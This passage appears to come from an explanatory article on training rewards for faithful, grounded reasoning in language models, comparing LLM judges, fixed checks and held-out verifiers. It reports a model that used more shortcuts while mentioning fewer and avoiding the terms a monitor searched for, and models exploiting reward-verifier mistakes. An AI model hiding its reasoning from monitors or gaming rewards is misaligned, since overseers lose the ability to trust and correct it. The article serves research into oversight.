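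The 61% overstates the drop in shortcuts the model mentioned. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were about 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned about 80 of those 126, down from about 89, and left about 46 unmentioned, up from about 11. It probably also used fewer of the telltale terms when it did mention a shortcut. A monitor that searched for those terms would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

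A grounding reward puts pressure on what a model writes, as Google's penalty did, although that penalty was not a grounding score. In the outage trace, the unsupported claim that such faults often take days to appear would lower the reward. The model could raise the reward by finding evidence for the claim, or by leaving it out and still blaming the update. Leaving it out would also remove the sentence from which an auditor could see why the model blamed the update.

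Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. A developer could follow that policy and still reward grounding by scoring only a separate explanation written for the user. That explanation might be well supported but differ from the reasoning behind the answer, so scoring it would improve grounding without ensuring process faithfulness.

### Which rewards have held up

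Kim and colleagues trained one chess model on ratings from an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, and another with VPS. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, which were not used in either reward, then rated the models' traces from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. The table also includes their ratings for a model trained with the answer reward alone.

| Reward for Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o's rating | Gemini 3 Flash's rating |
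|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Answer and GPT-4o mini's ratings | 2.25 | 2.65 |
| Answer and fixed checks (VPS) | 3.42 | 3.50 |

GPT-4o mini had rated the same four qualities during training, but its ratings led to no improvement in the other judges' scores. Kim and colleagues observed that the trained model often wrote informal, self-questioning traces, and suggest that GPT-4o mini scored this style as careful reasoning.

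The comparison somewhat favours VPS, because its fixed format supplies the specific moves and numbers that the clarity rating rewards. Even so, fixed checks have the best record so far as training signals. The model can't raise its score on a claim about a capture or a sum by wording it more persuasively, and judges not used in training also preferred the resulting traces. This evidence covers only chess and simple arithmetic, where a program can settle each claim.

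The evidence for learned verifiers is mixed. Tiwari and colleagues trained with no answer reward, while Pham and colleagues combined the verifier's score with an answer reward and saw answers improve. An answer reward limits how far a model can drift towards empty but high-scoring steps, but it doesn't help with a question like the cause of the outage, where nobody has a reference answer.

Yu and colleagues tested for one form of drift, in which a model rewarded for SR simply repeats the question in its trace. They also scored the traces with any restatement of the question removed, and the gains remained. The gains therefore didn't come only from repeating the question, though the scoring model might still make other errors.

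These experiments show why developers need a *held-out verifier*, one that plays no part in training. It should not supply the reward or label the reward model's training data, and developers should not use it to choose which version of the model to keep. Qwen3.5-27B did not meet this standard in the GRACE experiment. If the reward rises while the held-out score stalls or falls, the model has probably learned to exploit the reward verifier's mistakes. If both rise, real improvement is more likely, provided the two verifiers make different mistakes.

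A different model isn't enough as the held-out verifier if it performs the same kind of check. A verifier that only compares steps with evidence would miss the local-global gap, so developers would also need judges of alignment and closure. They could then edit the evidence and rerun the trained model, as Zhang and Li did with gene data. A model that had learned only to word its reasoning better would fail that test.
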